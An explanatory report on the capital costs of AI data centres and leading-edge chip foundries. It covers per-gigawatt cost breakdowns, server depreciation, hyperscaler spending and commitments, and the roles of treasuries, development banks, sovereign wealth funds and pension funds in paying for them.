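# Paying for AI data centres and chip foundries: capital requirements and the role of sovereign and government funds

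## Compute factories, chip foundries and state investors

An AI compute factory is a very large data centre whose owner uses it to train AI models or to run finished models for customers. A chip foundry is a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. Compute factories depend on chips that only a few foundries can make, and either kind of plant can cost tens of billions of dollars. Large technology companies have put up most of the money for the data centres. Governments also contribute through grants, tax credits, loans, loan guarantees and share purchases, and some invest through state-owned funds. Whether this is a good use of public money depends a lot on which kind of plant it goes into and on what private investors would have built anyway.

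### What a compute factory contains

Most of the expensive equipment stands in racks, cabinets that each hold dozens of accelerators. An accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe a typical modern rack with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The operator also needs storage, cooling, electrical gear to bring in power, and fast network links so that thousands of chips can work on one calculation.

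Companies give the size of AI data centres in gigawatts, the electric power that the computers can draw at one moment. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reports that one rack of Nvidia's training chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power roughly 7,000 to 8,000 racks, or about 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. Quartz also describes large campuses with "tens of thousands" of racks, which would need more than two gigawatts at that draw. Cooling and electrical losses add to these totals, and companies do not always say whether their figures include them.

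Power is a better measure of a data centre's size than floor area or the number of chips, because what a square metre or a chip represents changes with every generation of hardware. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, cited by Quartz. Builders also often have to wait for electricity. A company can build a large data centre in 18 to 36 months, while the transmission lines to supply it take five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on. A gigawatt figure doesn't show how much computing a site does, however, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

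Data centres of a gigawatt or more are new. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expected five to come online in 2026, each with a different operator.

### Where the chips come from

Most companies that design accelerators, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, rely on foundries to make them. A foundry makes chips in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes only other companies' designs, and Samsung of South Korea, which also makes its own, run most of the relevant fabs. Memory chips come from Micron in the United States and from Asian makers. Server companies such as Dell and Supermicro then assemble the chips and thousands of cheaper components into racks.

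Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, describe the main links in this chain as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high profits behind barriers that keep others out. They find the barriers especially clear in chip manufacturing. A newcomer needs a very expensive fab and know-how that is hard to copy, because a fab is profitable only if its yield (the share of working chips on each wafer) is high enough. This is hardest at the leading edge, the newest generation of manufacturing in volume production. In 2026 that is the "2-nanometre class", a name that no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip.

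A country can pay for a data centre on its own soil and still import most of what goes inside. The United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters, does this on a large scale. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than one percentage point to US growth, but only about 0.3 points after Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports. A government that wants chips made at home has to pay for a foundry, which uses different machines and involves different companies from a data centre.

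### Capital, running costs, debt and equity

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and servers. Running costs are continuing expenses such as electricity, maintenance and staff. Most of a compute factory's spending is capital expenditure. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the 72-GPU rack costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, buildings and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to operate, so nearly all the money is due before the rack earns anything.

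When an AI lab rents servers from a cloud company, the lab records the rent as a running cost, while the cloud company records its purchase of the same servers as capital expenditure.

When a company buys a server, it deducts part of the cost from its profit each year over the server's expected life, which accountants call depreciation. In a boom, this creates a very wide gap between cash and profit. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported in its second-quarter filing that it had spent $80.6 billion on capital expenditure in six months and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation on property and equipment. Its operations brought in $84.9 billion of cash over the same period, leaving about $4 billion of free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure), down from $24 billion a year earlier. A company whose free cash flow turns negative has to draw on its savings or raise outside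 money.

Companies raise outside money as debt or equity. A lender is owed fixed interest and repayment of the loan on a set date, whether or not the data centre does well. A shareholder owns part of the company's value but is owed no fixed payments, and is paid after the lenders if the company fails. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet issued about $52 billion of notes, which are debt, and raised about $50 billion by selling shares. About $19 billion of the share money came from preferred stock, a mix of debt and equity that pays 6.25% a year and later converts into ordinary shares.

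A guarantor pays nothing at first, but promises to pay if someone else does not. Governments do this for borrowers they want to help, and in 2026 technology companies do it for each other. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's next quarterly filing that, by the end of September, the company had promised up to $98.5 billion to back other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet will never have to pay most of that if the data centres' tenants pay their rent, but it could have to pay quickly if the tenants fail together.

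### Which public body is paying

News reports tend not to distinguish between different kinds of "state money". Public bodies differ in where their money comes from, what they have to earn back, and who bears the loss.

A treasury spends tax revenue and borrowed money, normally with a legislature's approval. It can give money away, as the US did with its grants to chipmakers under the CHIPS Act of 2022. Carpinelli and colleagues credit the act's incentives with helping some US plants into production. A tax credit also draws on the government's budget, because it reduces the tax the government collects. Either way, taxpayers bear the cost and get no financial return unless the government asks for one.

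A development bank lends for public purposes and expects most of its loans to be repaid. Germany's KfW, which is owned by the federal government and the German states, raises its money on the bond market. It can borrow cheaply because the federal government guarantees its debts, and it passes on part of the saving to its borrowers through lower interest rates. A company that borrows a billion euros at a slightly lower rate therefore receives help worth much less than a billion euros.

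Sovereign wealth funds invest assets that the state already owns, often built up from oil and gas income. Some seek only financial return, while others, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, also have national goals like building up new industries at home. These funds usually buy shares, which can make or lose money for the state. Losses can go unrecorded in that year's budget, which makes the funds' choices harder for outsiders to judge. A fund that buys shares in an AI company at the same price as private investors may not be subsidising it.

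A state-owned company invests to produce and sell goods or services. Électricité de France, the power company that the French state owns outright, sells electricity, and a data centre is a large customer. The company may also follow instructions from the state that a private utility would refuse. The resulting subsidy is then difficult to see because it is included in a price or a contract.

Public pension funds resemble sovereign wealth funds, but they hold money for people with pension claims. CPP Investments manages the contributions that Canadian workers and employers pay into the Canada Pension Plan, and it must earn a return for the people who will draw the pensions. If it put their savings into a weak project to please a minister, they would bear the loss. Despite its name, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a sovereign wealth fund, and nobody holds a pension claim on it.

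The categories overlap in practice. A sovereign wealth fund can own a state company, which can own a data centre developer, which can borrow from a development bank. Useful questions about any deal are which body signed it and whether that body paid a price that a private investor would have paid.

### Spent, committed and announced

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their plans for 2026 as $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, which add up to as much as $740 billion. The article's headline figure of $828 billion also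 includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now contains the AI lab xAI.

None of these figures covers AI alone. Alphabet's includes offices as well as servers and data centres, and Amazon's includes warehouses. The companies also count spending slightly differently. Meta, for example, includes repayments on some of its leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Most of the money goes into computing, so the total is good enough as a measure of scale, but it is a weaker measure of how much computing is being added. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's 2026 budget, as it stood in April, to higher prices for memory chips and other components, which buy no extra machines.

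Capital expenditure plans are also forecasts by company managers, who can change them. Microsoft lowered its figure for 2026 from $190 billion in April to about $170 billion by the end of October, while Alphabet raised the top of its range from $190 billion to $205 billion over the same months.

Commitments are harder to escape because the company has signed a contract. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of commitments at the end of October 2026 for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion of this is rent on future leases, and about $1.9 trillion is other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier.

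The $740 billion falls in one year, while the $3 trillion is spread over decades, with some of the leases lasting 30 years, so the two figures do not show that the companies quadrupled their spending. At the end of June, Alphabet had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which it classed only $200.7 billion as short-term. It had a further $85.2 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that would start at various dates up to 2031. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%* that Meta had $355.7 billion of leases, some starting as late as 2036, and $454.5 billion of contracts it could not cancel.

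The total also mixes different kinds of spending. Purchase commitments include servers, which will become capital expenditure on delivery, and electricity under "take-or-pay" contracts, in which the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it doesn't use it. They also include film and video rights at Alphabet and Amazon, and consumer gadgets at Meta. According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg count, the total leaves out existing debt and leases already running. It therefore measures neither spending on AI data centres alone nor everything the companies owe.

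The total probably counts some of the money twice, in effect. Meta's contracts include computing that it will rent from other companies' clouds. If the total also covers the cloud company, it includes both that company's orders for servers and Meta's promise to pay for using the same servers.

An announced investment may not be backed by a contract. Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion when Quartz described it. That total covers plans for sites at very different stages, and adding it to what Oracle has spent or signed for could count some of the same money twice. Estimates of need are even less firm. The consultancy McKinsey thinks companies must invest $5.2 trillion in AI data centres by 2030, but no particular company has promised to pay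 that.

Adding these figures together can count the same server three times. A company may include it in a programme announced in 2025, in a purchase order in 2026 and in capital expenditure when it arrives in 2027.

Public money goes through similar stages. Under the CHIPS Act, the US government first announced preliminary terms with a chipmaker, then signed a final award, and then paid in instalments as the company reached construction and production milestones. A chipmaker could therefore have received very little of the billions of dollars announced for it.

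## What a gigawatt of AI computing costs

A one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs about $38 billion to build and fill with computers, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's database of large sites. Servers and the network that connects them cost about $26 billion. The other $12 billion pays for land, the building, its power and cooling equipment, and the grid connection. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the total at $41 billion per gigawatt, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment.

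Epoch measures its gigawatt as "IT power", which excludes cooling and electrical losses. It assumes that a large cloud company's site needs up to 1.2 gigawatts from outside to run one gigawatt of computers, and that other operators need 1.4. A gigawatt measured where power enters the site supports fewer servers, so on that basis Epoch's figure for the same kind of data centre drops to about $30 billion.

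### Servers, networks, buildings and land

An article by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, describes a more detailed breakdown that the investment research firm Bernstein published in October 2026. It covers Vera Rubin, the generation of systems that Nvidia began shipping in volume that August. Bernstein measures the gigawatt at the site's power connection and assumes that the racks use about 78% of it, enough for 3,557 racks at 220 kilowatts each. Multiplying Bernstein's price for each rack component by 3,557 gives the first four rows below.

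| Part | $ billion per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 14.1 | 36% |
| Memory and storage | 6.4 | 16% |
| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| Other rack parts, including ordinary processors | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling plant | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| **Total** | **39.5** | **100%** |

Networking costs almost as much as the land and buildings. About half of that money pays for links between GPUs inside a rack, and most of the rest pays for links between racks. In an earlier Bernstein breakdown, reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), generators and turbines made up about 6% of the total cost, transformers about 5%, and the batteries that cover short power cuts about 4%.

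The same 2025 analysis put Nvidia's gross profit at roughly 29% of total spending on the data centre, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. The foundry that made the GPUs received about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or roughly 3%.

Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, finds that GPU rental specialists build their facilities for about half the capital cost per megawatt of a conventional cloud site. Dense racks need a tenth of the floor space or less. Liquid cooling works with warmer water, so in many climates the operator can do without mechanical chillers. The biggest difference from normal practice is in backup power. Conventional sites duplicate the whole chain of power equipment because they host services that must not go down, such as a bank's website. A training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after a power cut with seconds or minutes of work lost,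 so its owner can accept less protection.

A GPU costs the same in either kind of building, so the saving has to come from the facility, which is the smaller part of an AI site's cost. Cutting Epoch's $12 billion facility figure by a quarter would lower the total by 8%. Loizeau also warns that some of these sites will need refitting if their owners later want to run services that customers expect to be available at all times.

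### Turning the price into a yearly cost

Servers need replacing long before the building does, so their share of the up-front cost understates their share of the cost over time. To account for this, a second Epoch AI model estimates the annual cost of one gigawatt of IT power for a large US cloud company, which comes to about $8.5 billion. The estimate is for a site filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, from the Blackwell generation, the one before Vera Rubin.

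To get from a purchase price to a yearly cost, Epoch multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, written as a decimal, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The term (1 + r)^−n is the value today of one dollar received n years from now. The factor is the share of its price that the asset must earn each year, in equal amounts, to repay investors with their return by the end of its life. If investors required no return, the factor would be 1/n, or 0.20 for an asset that lasts five years. A positive r raises the factor, and r moves with interest rates.

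Epoch uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. A required return of 9% produces factors of about that size if the servers last five and a half years and the facility lasts fourteen. Applied to the up-front prices, they give:

- $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year for servers and networking
- $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year for the facility

The second figure is slightly rough, because Epoch treats land separately. Land does not wear out, so its only yearly cost in the model is the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, and maintenance, staff, taxes and water make up the small remainder. Servers and networking are 68% of the up-front price but about 73% of the yearly cost.

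The estimate is for a stylised data centre at average US prices. It assumes all power comes from the grid, while many real sites are adding their own gas turbines, which cost extra. Epoch also assumes the owner pays no sales tax on the equipment, since most states exempt it. An earlier version of the model gave $10.8 million per megawatt per year, compared with $8.5 million now. The difference is a poor guide to how fast prices are falling, because the earlier version described a site a tenth of the size with older servers.

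The lifespan of the servers affects the yearly cost more than any other number in the model. If they last three years, Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. If they last seven, it falls to about $7 billion. At a 9% return, the formula's factor is 0.395 over three years and 0.199 over seven, so the same $26 billion of equipment costs $10.3 billion a year in one case and $5.2 billion in the other, a bigger difference than the operator could make through wages, water or electricity.

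It also means that the owner of a gigawatt of AI computing has to keep buying new servers. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes a planned campus at Portsmouth that could go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. At five and a half years per generation, a one-gigawatt site would need three or four sets of servers, which would cost $78 billion to $104 billion at Epoch's current prices. A state that wants to keep its site up to date has to plan for the later purchases as well as the first.

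### The electricity bill

Epoch's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $0.59 billion a year. The computers can draw 1 gigawatt but use 71% of it on average. The site needs 1.14 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, with the extra 0.14 going to cooling and losses. Average demand is therefore 1 × 0.71 × 1.14 = 0.81 gigawatts. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost 8.34 cents each.

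Electricity is 7% of the yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by 7%, whereas a three-year server life would raise it by about half. Bernstein's electricity figure is higher, at $1.3 billion, because it assumes a price of 15 cents and a site that runs at full power all year. That is still equal to only about a fifth of the $6.6 billion a year that Bernstein gets by spreading the cost of a Vera Rubin data centre evenly over six years, without any return to investors.

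A shortage of electricity costs much more than the electricity itself. If the server racks arrive before the grid connection is ready, the owner loses about $520 million a month in server costs at Epoch's rates, compared with a monthly power bill of about $49 million. Companies therefore have good reason to pay above the market rate for power they can get soon.

### How long accelerators keep their value

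Investors have spent a year arguing about the lifespan because it matters so much, and companies use different figures in their own accounts. 财联社 lists a depreciation period of six years for Google's servers and network equipment, five for Amazon's, four to five for Meta's and two to six for Microsoft's computing equipment. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, uses six.

The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are too long. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and so overstate their profits (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

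The evidence on whether the chips physically survive is against Burry. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. A chip bought two years after launch would have served two years less. A much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta, which recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. But Meta was counting interruptions, not permanent failures, and a restart fixes most memory errors. At an American university computing centre with about a thousand newer GPUs, technicians replaced six cards, which works out at less than 1% a year.

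A working chip can still be a bad investment, however. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing falls by 70–80% in two years. Zeoli defends the long physical life of GPUs but agrees that they earn most of their money early. The capital recovery factor assumes the same earnings every year. If earnings instead halved each year, a fall of 75% in two years, Epoch's $26 billion of servers would have to earn more than $15 billion in their first year to pay for themselves at a 9% return, compared with $6.2 billion under equal payments. A company could use its chips for six years and still lose money on them if it missed the first year's earnings, for instance because the building was late.

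Once a company has bought its servers, their price no longer affects whether it should keep them running. It makes sense to run an old server as long as customers pay more than the cost of its electricity and upkeep, unless a newer server could make better use of the same power connection. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, reports Bernstein's view that operators will keep old GPUs for as long as they can while computing is scarce, but may have to remove them if they cannot get enough power or space for new ones. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems does about twice as many calculations as a gigawatt of Blackwell systems, so the power connection that old racks use may be worth more than the racks themselves.

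Computing was very scarce in 2026. NVIDIA told investors in August that its chips were fully in use at every cloud company it supplies, and called them "durable" and easy to move from one customer to another. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, because it sells the chips and had started to guarantee some of its customers' payments. But some lenders seem to agree. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's lenders had accepted a schedule that writes the GPUs down evenly over six years. The newsletter argues that the real test comes when the first rental contract ends and the customer negotiates a new price for a machine that is no longer the best available. Few of the contracts signed during the boom have reached that point.

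Accountants have a somewhat different complaint. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, objects that US rules don't require companies to split a data centre into components with separate lifespans, and that changes to a lifespan estimate affect only future years. Either can make depreciation a poor guide to what a company will soon have to spend. He is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough about the age of their chips for outsiders to judge the accounting and the returns separately.

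It seems fair to assume that a company will find some paying use for an accelerator for five or six years. It is much riskier to assume that the accelerator will keep earning what it did at the start, because nobody has yet seen rents for this many chips in a market with spare computing capacity. A lender or government that relies on income from the later years should probably test its calculations with a life of three or four years.

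### Why the estimates differ

Public estimates since 2025 range from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's estimates are the highest, and the server maker Foxconn's is also high.

| Estimate | Chips | $ billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | Current and future generations | 50–60 |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | GB200 | 35 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | 47.3 |
| Foxconn, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | 47 |
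| Nvidia, August 2026 | Vera Rubin | 60 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | GB200 | 36.5 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | Vera Rubin | 39.5 |

Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt should not count as a separate estimate. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes it to the company's chairman, Young Liu, who also spoke of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and a $1.3 billion power bill. All of these numbers were in a Bernstein report from earlier that month. *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* says Liu was quoting data but does not name the source. Foxconn builds such racks and surely knows what they cost, but it seems to have been repeating an analyst's forecast.

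Bernstein has since lowered that forecast by nearly $8 billion. In June it expected the price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the GPU, to climb from about $17 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. By October it had cut its assumption to around $31 before a 10% markup by Nvidia. It also assumed much less storage inside each rack and stopped counting some storage outside the racks, so part of the fall comes from a narrower definition of a rack. The estimated rack price fell from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, and the allowance for buildings, power and cooling from $15 billion to $12.7 billion per gigawatt.

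Newer chips account for less of the spread than one would expect from their rack prices. In Bernstein's October figures, which treat both generations alike, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs $3 billion (8%) more than a gigawatt of GB200. A Vera Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack, but it also draws much more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. Epoch AI likewise finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time and uses the same cost per watt for every generation.

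Nvidia's own figures are harder to reconcile with this. In 2025, Bernstein explained the difference by saying that Nvidia was thinking of future, more expensive generations of hardware. The next generation has now arrived, and Bernstein's estimate for it is still about $20 billion lower than Nvidia's. If Nvidia means a gigawatt of IT power, Bernstein's $39.5 billion becomes about $45 billion on the same basis, which narrows the gap.

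Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what Nvidia includes. Nvidia puts its revenue "opportunity" at $40 billion per gigawatt with Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell and $18 billion with Hopper. The $40 billion covers GPUs, ordinary processors, several kinds of networking and an add-on chip from Groq for very fast answers. That is more than Bernstein's $26.8 billion for complete racks, including memory. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the same call that most data centres would contain only the standard Vera Rubin racks, without the Groq chips. So $60 billion looks like the price for a customer who buys nearly everything Nvidia sells.

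Other estimates are higher than Bernstein's. In October 2026, Bank of America put the cost at $49 million to $57 million per megawatt, or $49 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). For a new US site, $40 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable working figure, but a sharp change in memory prices could move it by several billion dollars within months.

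### Does cheaper computing lower the total bill?

A fixed amount of computing costs about half as much with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems as with its earlier Blackwell systems. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems has a peak performance of about 8,960 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), against 4,269 for Blackwell. At Bernstein's October prices, the computing that cost $36.5 billion with Blackwell-based GB200 racks would cost about $19 billion with Vera Rubin. Nvidia claims far larger gains in actual use, with a 35-fold fall in the cost of each token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Because Nvidia sells these systems, a buyer planning a budget would do better to start from the factor of two.

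Total spending has nevertheless risen through every generation of cheaper computing. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The largest sites are growing faster than computing is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year. The price of computing would have to fall by more than two-thirds every year to keep the cost of the record site from rising.

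Cheaper chips from Nvidia's competitors have had little effect on the cost of a gigawatt. In Bernstein's model, Google's TPU v7 system costs $2.7 million, little more than a third of the price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. But each system uses about 80 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site needs 9,783 of them and costs $39.0 billion, compared with $39.5 billion for a Vera Rubin site. A site using OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, costs $34.6 billion, or 12% less than the Vera Rubin site. These sites use the same amount of power but may not do the same amount of useful work.

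Companies that have secured a gigawatt of power usually want to fill it with the best machines they can get. As long as their customers want more computing than they can supply, they buy more computing when its price falls, so the total bill depends mainly on how many gigawatts they build. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. Cheaper computing would reduce the bill if demand grew more slowly, or if a buyer needed only a fixed amount, such as a government buying computing for its universities.

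## What a leading-edge chip foundry costs

A new leading-edge fab costs roughly $22 billion to $28 billion, according to recent plans and estimates, compared with about $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. The purchase price is only part of what a fab costs, because its machines make nothing saleable until the chipmaker's engineers have learned to run them together. A data centre's owner, by contrast, buys finished machines and can rent them out soon after switching them on.

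### What the money buys

Machines take up most of the budget. TSMC has applied for a tax break on a possible plant in Brazos County, Texas, where it would spend $14 billion of the planned $22.6 billion on tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). Samsung planned a similar split for a Texas fab in 2021, with $11 billion for machinery and $6 billion for buildings and other property (Community Impact, 2021).

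The most expensive machines are for lithography, which uses light to print the circuit's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. One starts at $180 million, and a newer "high-NA" version that prints finer detail starts at $400 million, according to LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. Other tools lay down thin films, etch parts of them away and polish the surface flat. A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps in a modern fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

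All this happens in clean rooms, where filters keep the air almost free of dust, because a single particle can ruin a chip. The consultancy BCG finds that each major generation has needed 5–15% more mask layers than the one before (a mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer). More layers require more steps and more tools, and the tools need a bigger clean room, so the building and the equipment both cost more.

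In 2023, BCG estimated that building a 2-nanometre-class fab and running it for ten years would cost $35 billion to $43 billion. It assumed that chipmakers would quickly adopt high-NA lithography. TSMC instead prints its 2-nanometre chips with the older machines and plans to bring in high-NA in 2030, according to 张雅琦's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the company's October investor call. BCG's estimate probably overstates lithography costs, at least for a company that follows TSMC.

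Before it can sell anything, a chipmaker also has to develop its process, the full set of steps, materials and machine settings used to make the chips. This takes years of research and costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand wafers or a million. Estimates of the price of a fab usually leave out this cost.

The fab then runs for months with nearly all its costs and only part of its output. The yield of working chips starts low and rises as engineers track down the causes of defects. This reduces profits even at TSMC. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026 because it was shipping more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). On revenue of $46.7 billion, that is about $0.6 billion in one quarter. TSMC still had a gross margin of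 66.4%, thanks to its established processes. A company whose only fab was new would have nothing to offset the loss.

### What each estimate covers

The consultancy IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre fab able to start 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion. Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, reports that this was $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre fab, because it needs more EUV machines for the same output. IBS's figure was a forecast, since TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips only at the end of 2025. The figures from 2026 are companies' own plans and cover very different things.

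| Figure | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBS, earlier estimate | 28 | One 2-nanometre fab, 50,000 wafers a month |
| TSMC, Brazos County | 22.6 | One planned plant, with its own mask shop |
| Unnamed chipmaker, Sherman | 45 | Two planned fabs |
| Terafab, first stage | 16.8 | The first part of a campus |
| Terafab, initial phases | 55 | Several kinds of plant on one campus |
| Terafab, all phases | 119 | The same campus, fully built |

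TSMC's Texas plan is cheaper than IBS's fab, but the plant may simply be smaller. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026), which describes the application, gives no figure for wafer output. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reports on Texas documents that describe two fabs for $45 billion, or $22.5 billion each. That price is consistent with TSMC's, but it may not be independent confirmation because the unnamed chipmaker in Sherman may well be TSMC.

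Terafab is a chip campus that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas, with Intel as a partner. LaPedus uses its $55 billion price to argue that a leading-edge fab costs far more than the $20 billion usually quoted. But Terafab includes much more than a fab. The Texas Comptroller's (2026) project description covers chip design, masks, wafers, packaging, power generation and a facility for testing computers meant for space. Strategic Partnerships also lists water treatment and large batteries.

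Sources differ on how much of the campus $55 billion would buy. In SpaceX's filing, as LaPedus reports it, the money covers the "initial phases", while Strategic Partnerships says it covers only the first of four. The project description gives a range of $55 billion to $119 billion for up to four phases. Terafab AI, the company applying for the tax break, told the state that each phase could make chips independently and that phase two would cost about $23.8 billion in one of the two school districts involved.

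In August, SpaceX and Tesla announced a $16.8 billion first stage of Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. They expect it to use Intel's 14A process and want logic chips, memory, packaging and testing on the same site. An estimate of $22 billion to $28 billion for a single new fab still seems about right, and none of this shows that the price has doubled since IBS made its estimate.

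### From the price of a fab to the cost of a chip

A fab's utilisation is the share of its capacity that it actually uses. At full utilisation, IBS's fab would process 50,000 × 12 × 5 = 3 million wafers in five years. Spreading the $28 billion over those wafers gives:

- at full output, $28 billion ÷ 3.0 million = about $9,300 per wafer
- at 60% output, $28 billion ÷ 1.8 million = about $15,600 per wafer

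These figures leave out materials, labour and any return for investors. To recover its capital over five years with a 9% return, the fab has to earn $7.2 billion a year (a capital recovery factor of 0.257), or $12,000 per wafer at full output and $20,000 at 60%. IBS expected customers to pay about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. At that price, the fab would have $18,000 per wafer left for everything else at full output and $10,000 at 60%.

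A customer cares about working chips, so yield matters as much as utilisation. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and 80% of them work, the fab's purchase price adds about $195 to the cost of each good chip at full output, before any return. If only 40% work, it adds about $390. With a 40% yield and 60% utilisation, it adds about $650, more than three times as much as in the first case.

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which unit costs stop falling much. It is very high in leading-edge chipmaking, partly because the process is expensive to develop. Tom's Hardware estimates TSMC's capacity at about 90,000 2-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with about 40,000 at Intel's Fab 52 once it is running fully. If each company had spent $5 billion developing its process (an invented figure) and made wafers at those rates for five years, the development cost would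 be about $930 per wafer for TSMC and $2,080 for Intel. A different figure would change both costs but not their ratio.

TSMC also expects to run its 2-nanometre process in five fab phases within the first year. When engineers find a way to raise the yield in one phase, they can use it in the others.

### Why so few producers are left

McKinsey counts TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the three companies that make leading-edge chips. Only TSMC and Samsung run foundries that make them at scale.

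Rising fab costs explain much of why so few companies make leading-edge chips. As each generation gets more expensive, a chipmaker has to sell more wafers to cover its costs. Eventually a company with a small market share cannot get enough orders to fill the next fab, so it stays with older processes. GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, did this in 2018 when it stopped work on its 7-nanometre process. Customers who want the newest chips then take their orders to the remaining foundries, which makes it easier for those foundries to fill their next fabs.

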